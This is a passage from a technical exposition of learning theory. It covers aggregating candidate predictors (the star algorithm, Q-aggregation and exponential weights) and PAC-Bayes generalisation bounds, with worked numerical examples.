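With 50 candidates, T = 2 and 95% confidence, this bound is 0.065, compared with 0.004 in expectation. Audibert also showed that the square root is not an artefact of the proof. When the data come from a coin with a bias of order √((log m)/m), on some samples the wrong candidate gains a lead of order log m early and keeps it to the end. Nearly all the aggregates, and therefore their average, then put nearly all their weight on the wrong candidate, which gives an excess risk of order √((log m)/m).

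Lecué and Mendelson describe this as a failure with constant probability, but Audibert's proof only shows that the probability is at least m^(−C) for some constant C. This still rules out the guarantee above, because at δ = m^(−C) that guarantee would limit the excess risk for two candidates to order (log m)/m. The proof does not show how the rule behaves at 95% confidence with 2,000 examples.

### The star algorithm

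In the same paper Audibert proposed a procedure that avoids the problem and has no temperature to set:

1. Find the candidate with the lowest held-out loss, f̂.
2. Draw the line segment from f̂ to each of the other candidates. A point on the segment to f_j is the average (1 − t) f̂ + t f_j, with t between 0 and 1.
3. Output the point with the lowest held-out loss on any of these segments.

The segments form a star with f̂ at its centre. For squared loss the search is a short calculation. Let Δ_j be the held-out loss of f_j minus that of f̂, and let d_j² be the mean squared difference between their predictions on the held-out inputs. The loss at t is that of f̂ plus tΔ_j − t(1 − t)d_j², which is lowest at

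t = ½ (1 − Δ_j/d_j²),

or at t = 0 if Δ_j is larger than d_j². Mixing in f_j lowers the held-out loss by (d_j² − Δ_j)²/(4d_j²), and the algorithm uses the candidate for which this is largest.

Suppose two candidates have held-out losses of 0.100 and 0.104, and their predictions have a mean squared difference of 0.010. The algorithm gives the second a weight of 0.3, which lowers the held-out loss to 0.0991. It mixes two candidates only when the mean squared difference between their predictions is larger than the difference between their losses, so here it would keep the first candidate alone if the mean squared difference were 0.004 or less.

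Audibert stated the guarantee, with an error of C log(M/δ)/m, but omitted the proof, calling it "a long argument essentially based on convexity". For squared loss, the main idea can be explained in a few lines. Let r be the held-out loss and d(g,h) the root mean squared difference between two predictors on the held-out inputs. Let g be the output, f⋆ the candidate with the lowest risk, and G = r(f⋆) − r(g).

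1. The midpoint between f̂ and f⋆ is on the star. Because squared loss is curved, its held-out loss is below the average of r(f̂) and r(f⋆) by d²(f̂,f⋆)/4. Since r(f̂) is at most r(f⋆), G is at least d²(f̂,f⋆)/4.

2. On its own segment, g is the lowest point of a parabola, which implies that r(f̂) − r(g) is at least d²(f̂,g). Hence G is at least d²(f̂,g) too.

3. By the triangle inequality, d(f⋆,g) is at most 2√G + √G, so

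   r(g) ≤ r(f⋆) − d²(f⋆,g)/9.

4. On each example the losses of g and f⋆ differ by at most twice the difference between their predictions. Bernstein's inequality and a union bound over pairs of candidates therefore limit the sampling error in the comparison to about a·d(f⋆,g), where a is of order √(log(M/δ)/m), plus terms of order a². Subtracting d²/9 from a·d leaves at most 9a²/4, whatever d is.

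Without curvature, the last step would have nothing to subtract, and the error would be of order a, the slow rate. Hold-out selection needs the Bernstein condition to improve on this rate, but the star algorithm does not, because it can reduce the error by averaging when disagreements are large.

The output mixes at most two candidates. One would not be enough, by the lower bound for rules that pick a single candidate. *Aggregation via empirical risk minimization* (Lecué and Mendelson, 2009) gives a different procedure with the same rate. It uses half the sample to discard candidates that are clearly worse than the best, and the other half to find the lowest-loss weighted average of those that remain.

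### Q-aggregation

Dong Dai, Philippe Rigollet and Tong Zhang introduced Q-aggregation in 2012 for fixed inputs, and Lecué and Rigollet extended it to random inputs in 2014. It can spread weight over all the candidates. With f_w for the average of the candidates under weights w, and a uniform prior, the learner chooses the weights that minimise

(1 − ν) r(f_w) + ν ( w_1 r(f_1) + … + w_M r(f_M) ),

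where ν is between 0 and 1, often ½. The first part is the held-out loss of the average prediction, and the second is the average of the candidates' own losses. For squared loss, the second average exceeds r(f_w) by exactly V, the variance of the predictions under w, averaged over the held-out inputs. The criterion is therefore r(f_w) + νV. It is a convex quadratic function of the weights, so standard software can minimise it. A non-uniform prior p adds a penalty of (β/m) log(1/p(j)) per unit of weight on candidate j.

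At ν = 1 the first part disappears. Minimising the rest puts all the weight on the lowest held-out loss, or, with a KL penalty on the weights, gives exponential weights. At ν = 0 the learner minimises the loss of the average over all possible weights, which amounts to looking for the best combination of candidates, a harder task with a larger error. The proof shows why an intermediate value works. The criterion has curvature (1 − ν) in the predictions, so its minimiser satisfies

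r(f_w) ≤ r(f⋆) − νV − (1 − ν) d²(f_w,f⋆).

For ν = ½, the two subtracted terms add up to half the weighted average of d²(f_j,f⋆). The sampling error is at most of order √(log(M/δ)/m) times the weighted average of d(f_j,f⋆), plus terms of order log(M/δ)/m. The subtracted terms absorb this error candidate by candidate, as for the star algorithm. With ν = 1, only V would remain, which is almost zero when nearly all the weight is on one wrong candidate. If ν were 0, only the distance between f_w and f⋆ would remain, and this can be tiny even if f_w mixes many candidates that are all far from f⋆.

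Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, give the guarantee for bounded labels and predictions as

excess risk ≤ 2β (log M + log(1/δ))/m,

provided β exceeds a constant that depends on ν and the range. With a uniform prior β affects only the bound, so the learner has to choose only ν.

The table compares the methods on an unlucky sample from the coin example, with 990 ones and 1,010 zeros. About 8% of samples are at least this unlucky.

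| Procedure | Prediction | Excess risk over the better candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest held-out loss | 0 | 0.022 |
| Exponential weights, T = 4 | 0.007 | 0.016 |
| Star algorithm | 0.495 | −0.239 |
| Q-aggregation, ν = ½ | 0.490 | −0.238 |

With two constant candidates, the star is the whole interval from 0 to 1, so the star algorithm predicts the proportion of ones. Q-aggregation mixes a little less. In the earlier example with losses of 0.100 and 0.104, it gives the second candidate a weight of 0.1, compared with 0.3 for the star algorithm.

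How much these guarantees help at this sample size depends on C. With 50 candidates and 95% confidence, log(M/δ)/m is 0.0035. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the excess risk of hold-out selection by 0.074, so the new guarantee is smaller only if C is below about 21. To get a certificate, the learner still has to use Catoni's bound, with a margin of at most 0.042.

### Counting only the good candidates

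The log M in these bounds counts every candidate, including hopeless ones. Under the Bernstein condition exponential weights do better. For temperatures above a constant that depends on the condition, earlier PAC-Bayes results that Lecué and Mendelson quote replace log M by

log of the sum over j of exp( −(m/2T) × excess risk of f_j ),

and they hold with high probability. If five of the 50 candidates are equally good and the other 45 are worse by 0.02, this is 1.7 at T = 4, compared with log 50 = 3.9. Lecué and Mendelson proved a similar result for low temperatures. The learner needs no knowledge of which candidates are good, because the procedure is the same.

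In 2023 Jaouad Mourtada, Tomas Vaškevičius and Nikita Zhivotovskiy obtained local bounds of this kind without the Bernstein condition. They used Catoni's localisation technique, which in the analysis replaces the prior with one that already favours low-risk predictors. They sharpened Leung and Barron's guarantee in expectation for exponential weights, and proved high-probability bounds for Q-aggregation that improve on the original ones for both fixed and random inputs. A local bound is most useful when a wide search includes many poor settings. It gains little when the candidates are 50 near-copies of one predictor, because they are all about equally good.

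### Candidates built from the same labels

Everything so far requires the learner to fix the candidates before it uses the held-out labels. If the candidates are affine estimators, it can skip the split and use all 10,000 examples both to fit the candidates and to combine them. An affine estimator predicts AY + b at the observed inputs, where Y is the vector of labels and the matrix A and vector b do not depend on the labels. Examples include least squares, ridge regression, and the mean prediction of a Gibbs posterior for linear regression with squared loss and a Gaussian prior, since that mean is a ridge estimate. The mean predictions of fifty such posteriors with different prior widths and temperatures are therefore fifty affine estimators.

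Dai, Rigollet and colleagues (2013), in *Aggregation of Affine Estimators*, adapted Q-aggregation to this case, for fixed inputs and Gaussian noise of known variance σ². An estimator that has already seen the labels fits them too well, so they add a penalty of 4σ² times the trace of A_j, which for least squares is the number of parameters. They also add a KL penalty on the weights. If no A_j stretches a vector, and ν = ½, then with probability at least 1 − δ the aggregate's mean squared error at the observed inputs is at most the smallest value over j of

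error of candidate j + ( 4σ² trace(A_j) + 20σ² log(M/δ) )/n.

The multiplier is 1, but the trace term can be larger than the candidate's own error. For least squares with 100 parameters, σ = 0.1 and n = 10,000, the noise contributes 0.0001 to that error, while the trace term is 0.0004. Pierre Bellec removed the trace term in 2018. According to Peng's summary of the result in *Optimal rates for aggregation of affine estimators* (2026), Q-aggregation has an error of order log(M/δ)/n for affine estimators whose matrices are not too far apart, the same order as for frozen candidates.

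Exponential weights still have a high-probability guarantee, but it is weaker. Dai and colleagues proved a bound that multiplies the best candidate's error by 1 + 128σ²/(3λ), where λ is their temperature on the scale of total squared error. Under the same condition on the matrices, the smallest λ they allow is 64σ², which gives a multiplier of 1.67. A larger λ brings the multiplier closer to 1 but increases the term with log(M/δ) in proportion to λ.

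Peng's own results, from September 2026, concern a harder target, the best weighted average of the candidates. The procedure minimises Mallows' C_p, which is the squared error of the average on the labels plus 2σ² times the trace of its matrix. With high probability, the excess error is of order M/n for up to √n candidates and of order √( log(1 + M/√n)/n ) for more. Peng proved that no procedure can improve on these orders, which are the same as for frozen candidates. The proof again relies on a negative quadratic term from the curvature of the criterion. For 50 candidates and n = 10,000, M/n is 0.005 and (log M)/n is 0.0004, ignoring constants. Competing with the best average is therefore worthwhile if that average beats the best single candidate by more than a few thousandths.

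Like the earlier fixed-design theorem for exponential weights, all these results for affine estimators cover only the inputs already observed.

### Unbounded labels

Kostin and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, it is an open question whether optimal high-probability guarantees exist for this kind of aggregation in regression with random inputs. The remark follows a weaker bound for unbounded labels, and the paper's list of open problems specifies that the question concerns unbounded, sub-Gaussian data, whose tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution. It is therefore consistent with the theorems for the star algorithm and Q-aggregation, stated a few paragraphs earlier in the same appendix, which cover random inputs but assume bounded labels and predictions. For losses in [0,1], as in the running example, the question is settled. With fixed inputs, the theorem of Dai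 and colleagues also allows Gaussian noise.

For unbounded labels and random inputs, Kostin and colleagues rely on a method called hyper-sparse aggregation, which also combines two candidates. Its error is of order

(1 + log(1/δ)) × log M × log m / m.

With 50 candidates, m = 2,000 and δ = 0.05, this is 17 times as large as (log M + log(1/δ))/m, ignoring constants. Most of the difference comes from the factor log m, which is 7.6.

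Their application shows why a learner may need a high-probability guarantee. They train many linear models on plentiful data from one population, then use a few labelled examples from another to find the models that also work well there. The algorithm builds a confidence set around an aggregate, discards the models outside it and repeats. If the aggregate is bad on the one sample available, the algorithm may discard the best model, even if the aggregate does well on average. Their theory therefore requires a procedure such as Q-aggregation or the star algorithm, but they used exponential weights in their experiments.

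## Drawing one candidate from the exponential weights

Classification error is not convex, so averaging predictors may not reduce it. The learner can instead draw candidate ρ_j with probability equal to its exponential weight w_j, which is proportional to exp(−λ r(ρ_j)), where r is the loss on the m = 2,000 held-out examples, and then draw a predictor from ρ_j. Most PAC-Bayes theory for classification concerns draws of this kind.

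The risk of the draw is w_1 R(ρ_1) + … + w_50 R(ρ_50). This is a weighted average of the candidates' risks, so it never falls below the risk of the best candidate. In the coin example, averaging the two predictions reduced the risk by w(1 − w) because the candidates disagreed. The draw gets no such reduction, so its excess risk is (1 − w)/√m. Like every rule that outputs one of the two candidates, it is limited to the slow rate in this example, so a fast rate needs an assumption such as the Bernstein condition.

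### The oracle inequality under a Bernstein condition

Suppose that losses lie in [0, C] and that the Bernstein condition holds with β = 1 and constant K, relative to a reference θ⋆ at least as good as every candidate. Alquier proves that for λ = m/max(2K, C) the expected excess risk of the draw over θ⋆ is at most

2 × the smallest value over ρ of { excess risk of ρ + max(2K, C) KL(ρ‖π)/m }.

The proof follows that of Catoni's bound, with two changes at the start.

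1. *Bernstein's inequality replaces Hoeffding's.* Let U be the loss of θ⋆ minus the loss of θ on one example. Since U is at most C, the expectation of exp( t(U − E[U]) ) is at most exp( g(tC) t² E[U²] ), where g(x) = (eˣ − 1 − x)/x². Hoeffding's inequality would put a constant in place of E[U²], but here a candidate that rarely differs from θ⋆ has a small exponent.

2. *The excess risk absorbs the variance.* Write x for the excess risk of θ. By the Bernstein condition, E[U²] is at most Kx. Taking t = λ/m and multiplying over the m examples shows that exp( λ[ (1 − s)x − r(θ) + r(θ⋆) ] ) has expectation at most 1, with s = K g(λC/m) λ/m. The variance term has become a fraction s of the quantity that the learner wants to bound.

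3. *The usual steps.* Averaging over the prior and applying the Donsker-Varadhan formula and Jensen's inequality bounds (1 − s) times the expected excess risk of the draw by the expectation of r(ρ) − r(θ⋆) + KL(ρ‖π)/λ, with the exponential weights as ρ. These weights minimise that expression, so any fixed ρ can take their place, and for a fixed ρ the expectation of r(ρ) − r(θ⋆) is its excess risk.

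4. *The choice of λ.* With λ = m/max(2K, C), λK/m is at most 1/2 and g is at most g(1), which is below 1. Hence s is at most 1/2, and dividing by 1 − s at most doubles the bound.

Since g(1) is about 0.72, s is really at most 0.36, and a factor of 1.56 would do instead of 2.

For M candidates with equal prior weights, the bound is twice the best candidate's excess risk plus 2 max(2K, C) log M/m. In the running example with K = 1, λ is 1,000 and the second term is 0.008. With K = 5, λ is 200 and the term is 0.039. If θ⋆ is the best candidate, K can be much larger. In the earlier near-tie, K is 50 and the term is 0.39, which is too large for the bound to be useful.

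The rate requires λ proportional to m, because the error contains the term (log M)/λ. For an exponent β below 1, the same method works with λ of order m^(1/(2−β)), ignoring logarithms. This order grows from √m at β = 0, where nothing is assumed, to m at β = 1.

The recommended λ depends on K, which the learner rarely knows. Picking the candidate with the lowest held-out loss doesn't require K, and neither does setting λ to m or higher, where the draw behaves much like hold-out selection. By the Donsker-Varadhan formula, the draw's held-out loss exceeds the lowest by at most log M/λ, or 0.002 at λ = m. Blanchard and Massart's proof compares held-out losses, and it also works for the draw with this amount added. With ε = 1/2, the additive term in their theorem rises from 0.016 to 0.020.

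### Catoni's localised prior

To reduce the log M in this bound, we can again use Catoni's localisation technique, with prior weights proportional to π(θ) exp(−λR(θ)/4). These weights depend on the unknown distribution but not on the sample, so they form a valid prior. We cannot compute them, but they appear only in the analysis, and the learner still draws with the same weights as before.

In the proof, the divergence from the localised prior contains an extra term, λ/4 times the excess risk, which uses up another quarter of the left side. Alquier's version, under the same condition and with the same λ, bounds the expected excess risk by the smallest value over ρ of

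3 × excess risk of ρ + 4 max(2K, C) KL(ρ‖localised prior)/m.

With M candidates and the best of them as the reference, the divergence is the logarithm of the sum over j of exp(−λx_j/4), where x_j is the excess risk of candidate j. This sum is roughly the number of candidates nearly as good as the best.

In the earlier example with five equally good candidates and 45 worse ones, the sum is 5.3 for K = 1. The bound is then 0.0067, compared with 0.0078 without localisation. The improvement is small because localisation doubles the constant in front. Localisation helps only if the sum is below √M, about 7 here. If a single candidate is better than all the others by 0.02, the bound falls to 0.0011.

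For infinite sets of predictors, the localised prior removes a factor of log n. Catoni measures the size of such a set by a dimension d, the largest value over all b > 0 of b times the average excess risk under weights proportional to π(θ) exp(−bR(θ)). If the prior mass within ε of the lowest risk grows like ε^d, this agrees with the exponent d. For a Gibbs posterior computed on n examples, the error without localisation is at most

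2d max(2K, C) log( eCn/(d max(2K, C)) )/n,

and with localisation it is at most 12d max(2K, C)/n. The second is smaller only when the logarithm exceeds 6. With K = C = 1 and the 8,000 training examples, this requires a dimension below 27. Catoni gives a similar warning about the more elaborate bounds in the monograph, which have looser constants and are usually better only for large samples, and advises practitioners to try the simplest ones first.

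Catoni also bounded the divergence from the localised prior in terms of a Gibbs distribution built from the data, which gives a version that a learner can compute. This version has several parameters to set, and Alquier knows of no application to neural networks. When the candidates come from several model families, a two-step localisation reduces the influence of families that do badly on the data.

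### Lecué's rates for classifiers

The margin condition gives intermediate rates. For M classifiers with outputs −1 and 1, Lecué's *Optimal oracle inequality for aggregation of classifiers under low noise condition* (2006) writes the exponent in the Bernstein condition as 1/κ, with κ at least 1, and takes the best possible classifier as the reference. For every a > 0, the classifier's expected excess risk is at most

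2(1 + a) × (excess risk of the best candidate) + C_a ( (log M)/n )^(κ/(2κ−1)),

where C_a is a constant and n counts the examples used for the weights. At κ = 1 the exponent is 1, and at κ = 2 it is 2/3. With 50 candidates and 2,000 held-out examples, the rates are 0.002 and 0.016 before constants. As κ grows, the exponent approaches 1/2 and the rate 0.044. Lecué also proves that no classifier can improve on these rates in the worst case.

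This procedure takes a weighted majority vote instead of drawing one candidate. It computes the weighted average of the 50 outputs, a number between −1 and 1, and predicts its sign. The proof uses the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − Yf), which is linear for f between −1 and 1, so the hinge risk of the average is exactly twice the error probability of a classifier drawn with the same weights. Halving Lecué's bound on the excess hinge risk therefore gives a guarantee for the draw with the same rate and with 1 + a in place of 2(1 + a). The bound for the vote has the extra factor of 2 because the proof bounds the vote's error by comparing it with the draw's, as is usual for majority votes.

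Lecué proves a sharp inequality for the hinge risk too. For the draw, it implies that the expected excess risk over the best candidate is at most of order

√( x^(1/κ) (log M)/n ) + ( (log M)/n )^(κ/(2κ−1)),

where x is the best candidate's own excess risk. The square root is the sampling error that multipliers above 1 conceal. At κ = 1 and x = 0.05 it is about 0.010, five times the second term.

The weights are proportional to exp(−2 × number of errors), whatever κ is, so the learner does not need to know the noise level. Lecué suggests that the vote overfits less than picking the classifier with the fewest errors, since other good classifiers can balance one that fits the sample too closely. At this temperature the balancing is limited, because each additional error divides a classifier's weight by about 7.4. A classifier with three more errors than the best one has about 1/400 of the best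 one's weight.

In one application, the candidates are classifiers built at several resolutions on one part of the sample. There are only four of them when n = 10,000. The remaining examples, about n/log n of them, determine the weights. The combination attains the best possible rate and does not require knowledge of κ or the smoothness of the problem.

### Stability and a price without log M

All the guarantees so far contain log M or a localised substitute. Another approach relies on the small influence that any single example has on the draw at a high temperature. Replacing one held-out example changes each candidate's loss by at most 1/m, so it changes each probability w_j by a factor of at most exp(2λ/m). This factor is 1.05 at λ = √m (about 45) and 7.4 at λ = m.

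Lever, Laviolette and Shawe-Taylor (2010), in *Distribution-Dependent PAC-Bayes Priors*, built on Catoni's localisation, and in 2013 they published a bound of this type that uses the whole sample. Let G be the exponential weights and G⋆ the same weights with the true risk R in place of r. As a prior, G⋆ is legitimate, and the divergence k = KL(G‖G⋆) turns out to be small. From the definitions,

k + KL(G⋆‖G) = λ × [ (R − r averaged over G) − (R − r averaged over G⋆) ].

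The Seeger-Langford bound with G⋆ as the prior limits the size of the first average to √((k + L)/(2m)) and that of the second to √(L/(2m)), where L = log(2√m/δ). Therefore k is at most λ/√(2m) times √(k + L) + √L. Since k is the product of √(k + L) − √L and √(k + L) + √L, we can divide by the second factor:

√(k + L) ≤ √L + λ/√(2m).

Squaring gives k ≤ λ√(2L/m) + λ²/(2m). *Data-dependent PAC-Bayes priors via differential privacy* (Dziugaite and Roy, 2018) restates the theorem but mistakenly omits L from the square root. The bound does not depend on the number of candidates, so it also covers infinite sets. At λ = √m, k is at most √(2L) + 1/2, which grows extremely slowly with m. At λ = m, the bound on k grows in proportion to m, and the resulting margin, √(L/(2m)) + λ/(2m), is above one half.

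There is a simpler bound for a single draw. With probability at least 1 − δ over both the sample and the draw, Maurer (2024), in *Generalization of Hamiltonian algorithms*, shows for losses in [0,1] that

R(ρ_j) ≤ held-out loss of ρ_j + λ/m + √( log(1/δ)/(2m) ).

*PAC-Bayes Analysis Beyond the Usual Bounds* (2020) gives a related result for Gibbs priors that depend on the data. The penalty for that dependence grows like λ/√n and is about 7 at λ = √n for losses in [0,1].

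The table shows the penalty for increasing λ with 50 candidates and 2,000 held-out examples. The union bound gives a margin of 0.042 at every λ.

| λ | Held-out loss of the draw above the lowest, at most | Bound on k | Maurer's margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 (√m) | 0.087 | 4.4 | 0.050 |
| 332 | 0.012 | 56 | 0.193 |
| 1,000 | 0.004 | 337 | 0.527 |
| 2,000 (m) | 0.002 | 1,173 | 1.027 |

Even at λ = √m, stability does not give a tighter guarantee than the union bound for 50 candidates, since log 50 is only 3.9. It does for a million candidates, because the union bound's margin rises to 0.065 while Maurer's stays at 0.050.

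But a narrow margin is little use if the learner has drawn a poor candidate. At λ = √m, 49 candidates that each lose 0.087 more than the best one still together hold half the weight. The held-out loss of the draw therefore depends on the number of candidates. The draw's excess risk over the best candidate includes about λ/m for stability and up to log M/λ for the weight left on worse candidates. Their sum is smallest at λ = √(m log M), where it is 2√((log M)/m), or 0.088. So stability removes log M from the certificate but not from the oracle inequality, and the lower bound of Juditsky and colleagues shows that no other argument could remove it without further assumptions.

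### Differential privacy

In the study of confidential data, this insensitivity is called differential privacy. An algorithm is ε-differentially private if replacing any one example changes the probability of any set of outputs by a factor of at most e^ε. In 2007 Frank McSherry and Kunal Talwar proposed drawing with exponential weights to achieve this. By the calculation above, one draw from the 50 candidates is differentially private with ε = 2λ/m.

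Privacy limits overfitting through a theorem of Cynthia Dwork and colleagues, which Dziugaite and Roy use. Imagine that the learner drew its candidate using one sample and tested it on an independent one. Going back to a single sample multiplies the probability of any bad event by at most e^k, apart from an added δ/2, where now

k = mε²/2 + ε√( m log(4/δ)/2 ).

The union bound multiplies the failure probability by M, so k takes the place of log M. At λ = √m, k is 5.0 and Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 0.047. The union bound is slightly better with 50 candidates, but its margin rises to 0.055 with 10,000. At λ = m, ε is 2 and k exceeds 4,000, which is more than the number of held-out examples.

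Dziugaite and Roy wanted to choose a prior, not a final candidate. If an ε-private algorithm chooses the prior from the sample, the Seeger-Langford bound still holds for every posterior, with k added to the numerator and a slightly larger logarithm. They write that the best ε is often much less than one. An exact draw from a Gibbs posterior is trivial for 50 candidates but intractable for neural networks, so they prove that noisy gradient descent can choose the centre of a Gaussian prior if its output is close enough to such a draw.

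They also explain why the bound of Lever and colleagues must be loose at large λ. The bound depends on λ but not on the data distribution, so it must hold for even the worst distribution. Networks drawn at large λ overfit when the labels are random but not when they are real. The bound has the same value in both cases, so it must be large enough to cover the overfitting on random labels and cannot be useful on real ones.

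### A price that depends on the draw

For low temperatures, the price therefore has to depend on the data. One can obtain such a price from the weight of the drawn candidate. With a uniform prior, w_j/(Mw_j) is 1/M. If we divide exp(γ(R(ρ_j) − r(ρ_j))) by Mw_j, its average over the draw is the plain average over all 50 candidates. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the expectation of that average, and Markov's inequality gives, with probability at least 1 − δ over the sample and the draw,

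R(ρ_j) ≤ r(ρ_j) + γ/(8m) + ( log(Mw_j) + log(1/δ) )/γ.

The learner must fix γ in advance, but γ need not equal the λ in the weights. The penalty log(Mw_j) is at most log M at any temperature. With γ = 332, the margin is 0.042 if one candidate has all the weight and 0.035 if the drawn candidate has a weight of 0.1.

Maurer (2025), in *Generalization of the Gibbs algorithm with high probability at low temperatures*, starts from the same identity for general sets of predictors and replaces the complexity term with an upper bound that is easier to interpret. For any r₀, the term is at most λr₀ + log(1/p), where p is the prior mass of predictors whose empirical loss is at most r₀ above the drawn predictor's. A predictor therefore has a better guarantee if many others fit the data about as well. Maurer takes this as support for the belief that wide minima of the training loss generalise well.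 Most earlier bounds become useless once λ exceeds n. *Generalization of Gibbs and Langevin Monte Carlo Algorithms in the Interpolation Regime* (2025) reports this limit for a well-known bound by Maxim Raginsky and colleagues.

In one of Maurer's examples, a network has a test error of about 0.01 after training on 10,000 images, with λ around 100,000. The bound can explain this if the prior puts a mass of at least about e^(−100), or 4 × 10^(−44), on networks with training loss below 0.001. That is plausible, but the mass is too small to check by sampling from the prior. With 50 candidates, the learner can bound the penalty by counting. If 20 of them have held-out losses no more than 0.002 above the drawn one's, then at λ = 500 the penalty is at most 1 + log(50/20), or about 1.9.

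This penalty is close to log M when one candidate is clearly best, since λ of order m gives that candidate nearly all the weight. The penalty is small when many candidates are tied, but then it hardly matters which one the learner draws.

### Temperatures chosen from data

In practice, learners tune λ on the data too. A union bound over a fixed grid accounts for this choice, but it does not describe the temperatures that common tuning methods select. *Statistical Guarantees for Data-driven Posterior Tempering* (Ray, Avella Medina and Rush, January 2026) studies these temperatures for Bayesian posteriors that raise the likelihood to a power α. With the log-likelihood loss, such a posterior is a Gibbs posterior with λ = αn.

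They first simulated linear regressions with two or three coefficients and up to 5,000 examples, and tuned α by five methods. Leave-one-out cross-validation of the squared error gave an α that settled near a constant, so λ grew in proportion to n. With a 70-30 split into training and test data, the selected λ was effectively infinite on about half the samples, which removes the prior's influence. On the rest, α shrank roughly like n^(−0.6), so λ grew only like n^(0.4). When the model omitted a relevant variable, a Bayesian form of cross-validation gave α of order 1/n, so λ hardly grew.

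Their theorems describe the posterior in each case as n grows:

- If λ tends to infinity more slowly than n, the posterior approaches a normal distribution centred at the maximum likelihood estimate, with variance of order 1/λ. If λ stays bounded, this fails in general.
- The posterior mean differs from the maximum likelihood estimate by an amount of order 1/λ. This is negligible compared with the sampling error, of order 1/√n, only if λ grows faster than √n. The n^(0.4) from the split falls short of that.
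- If the tuning method selects an infinite λ with some fixed probability, the limit is a mixture of a normal distribution and a point mass at the maximum likelihood estimate.

According to the abstract, α may depend on the data in an arbitrary way, but the theorems for finite λ require the ratio of the selected α to some fixed sequence to tend to 1, which is a stronger condition than having the right order of magnitude. The results also assume a fixed number of parameters and are asymptotic, so they give no bound for a learner with 2,000 held-out examples. They describe the shape of the posterior, not its excess risk over the best temperature.

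Predictions can be stable even when the selected temperature is not. On random subsamples of 5,000 from a US wage survey of 28,155 men, the split again gave an infinite λ for some subsamples and a finite λ for others, but the posterior means were stable across subsamples.

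## Weighting support vector machines trained on small subsets

The methods so far fix all their candidates before using one common held-out set, and most of their theorems leave the user to choose the temperature. In *A Strongly Quasiconvex PAC-Bayesian Bound*, Thiemann, Igel and colleagues (2017) instead train many support vector machines on small random subsets and validate each on all the examples it did not see. They then find the weights and the temperature together by minimising a bound. Thiemann, Igel and Seldin (2016) had called an earlier version *PAC-Bayesian Aggregation without Cross-Validation*, because most PAC-Bayes methods still tuned the temperature by cross-validation.

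A support vector machine (SVM) separates two classes with the boundary that lies as far as possible from the training examples of either class. A kernel, a function that measures how similar two examples are, lets the boundary curve. Training time for kernel SVMs grows faster than the square of the number of examples, so training many SVMs on small subsets can take less time than training one on all the data.

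Each of M machines trains on s of the n examples and is validated on the other m = n − s. If the learner with 10,000 examples trains 50 machines on 100 examples each, it can validate every machine on 9,900 examples instead of 2,000.

### Overlapping validation sets

Any two of these machines share nearly all their validation examples, and one may be validated on examples used to train the other. Their validation errors are therefore strongly dependent, but the bound does not require independence.

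Consider one machine h. Its validation examples are independent of its training subset, so its validation error r(h) is an average of m independent terms with expectation R(h). It follows that exp( m kl(r(h)‖R(h)) ) has expectation at most 2√m. The proof averages these exponentials over the prior and applies Markov's inequality once, to the average. The expectation of an average is the average of the expectations even when the terms are dependent, so it too is at most 2√m. With probability at least 1 − δ, for all weights ρ on the machines at once,

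kl( r(ρ) ‖ R(ρ) ) ≤ B, where B = ( KL(ρ‖π) + log(2√m/δ) ) / m.

This is the Seeger-Langford bound with a slightly larger logarithm. The learner must choose the subsets without regard to the examples in them, the prior must not depend on the sample, and each machine must depend only on its own subset. Nothing in the proof is specific to SVMs, so the machines could be replaced by 50 posteriors, each trained on a different random 8,000 examples.

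Under a uniform prior over M machines, the KL term in the bound is at most log M. If all the weight is on one machine with a validation error of 0.10, the bound is 0.116 with 50 machines and 0.119 with 10,000. The corresponding bound for a common held-out set of 2,000 examples is 0.127 with 50 candidates. The drawback of using small subsets is that each machine is trained on only 100 examples.

### A bound for every γ at once

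The kl bound is awkward to minimise because it is not convex in the weights. Thiemann and colleagues therefore relax it. Since kl(q‖p) is at least (p − q)²/(2p) when q is below p, the bound implies that R(ρ) − r(ρ) is at most √(2R(ρ)B). For any γ > 0, this square root is at most γR(ρ)/2 + B/γ. Collecting the terms in R(ρ) gives the PAC-Bayes-λ bound. With probability at least 1 − δ, for all weights ρ and all γ between 0 and 2 simultaneously,

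R(ρ) ≤ r(ρ)/(1 − γ/2) + ( KL(ρ‖π) + log(2√m/δ) ) / ( γ(1 − γ/2)m ).

The parameter the bound is named after is written γ here because it is scaled differently from the earlier λ. In the earlier notation, λ = γm and the temperature is 1/γ. The learner may choose γ after seeing the data, and the bound needs no extra term for a grid of values, because γ enters only after the probabilistic part of the proof, and the remaining algebra holds for every γ.

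For the earlier candidate, with training loss 0.10 and a divergence of 50 on 8,000 examples, the best γ gives a certificate of 0.146. Catoni's bound gave 0.158 with the best λ known in advance, and the Seeger-Langford bound gave 0.140. Once the learner has found its weights, it can put them into the kl bound and report the smaller value without increasing δ.

### Updating the weights and γ in turn

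For a fixed γ the bound is convex in the weights, and for fixed weights it is convex in γ. Both minimisers have simple formulas, so the learner starts with some γ and alternates between two updates:

1. Set the weight of each machine in proportion to π(h) exp( −γ m r(h) ). Subtracting the lowest validation error from every r(h) first leaves the weights unchanged and prevents the computer from dividing zero by zero.
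2. Compute r(ρ) and B for these weights, and set γ = 2/( 1 + √(1 + 2r(ρ)/B) ).

At this γ the bound equals r(ρ) + B + √(2r(ρ)B + B²), so the gap between the bound and r(ρ) shrinks like 1/m when the validation error is near zero. The updated γ never exceeds 1. With 50 machines and all the weight on one whose error is 0.10, it is about 0.15.

Neither update can increase the bound, so its value converges. It might converge to a local minimum, however, since the bound is not convex in ρ and γ jointly. To find out when this can happen, Thiemann and colleagues substitute the first update into the bound, which leaves a function of γ alone. Wherever the slope of this function is zero, it curves upwards if

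variance of γ m r(h) under the weights < 2KL(ρ‖π) + log(4m/δ²).

If this holds at every such point, there is only one minimum and the updates reach it. The left side is the variance of the exponents in the weights, so the condition can fail when many machines are clearly worse than the best one but together still hold substantial weight.

Under a uniform prior, this cannot happen if the number of machines, M, is small enough. A machine whose exponent exceeds the best machine's by z has weight at most exp(−z), so it adds at most z² exp(−z) to the variance, which is never more than 4/e². The condition therefore holds whenever M is at most 1 + (e²/4) log(4m/δ²), which is 31 in the running example. Including the other machines' weights in the denominator raises this limit to 288, which covers all 50 machines.

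Thiemann and colleagues also give a finer condition that depends on the validation errors. Across their eight datasets, it guaranteed a single minimum for between 23 and 160 machines on average. They used many more machines in some experiments, and the function was convex every time they plotted it. Seldin notes that the updates miss the global minimum in some examples, but the certificate is still valid in those cases.

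### Experiments on eight datasets

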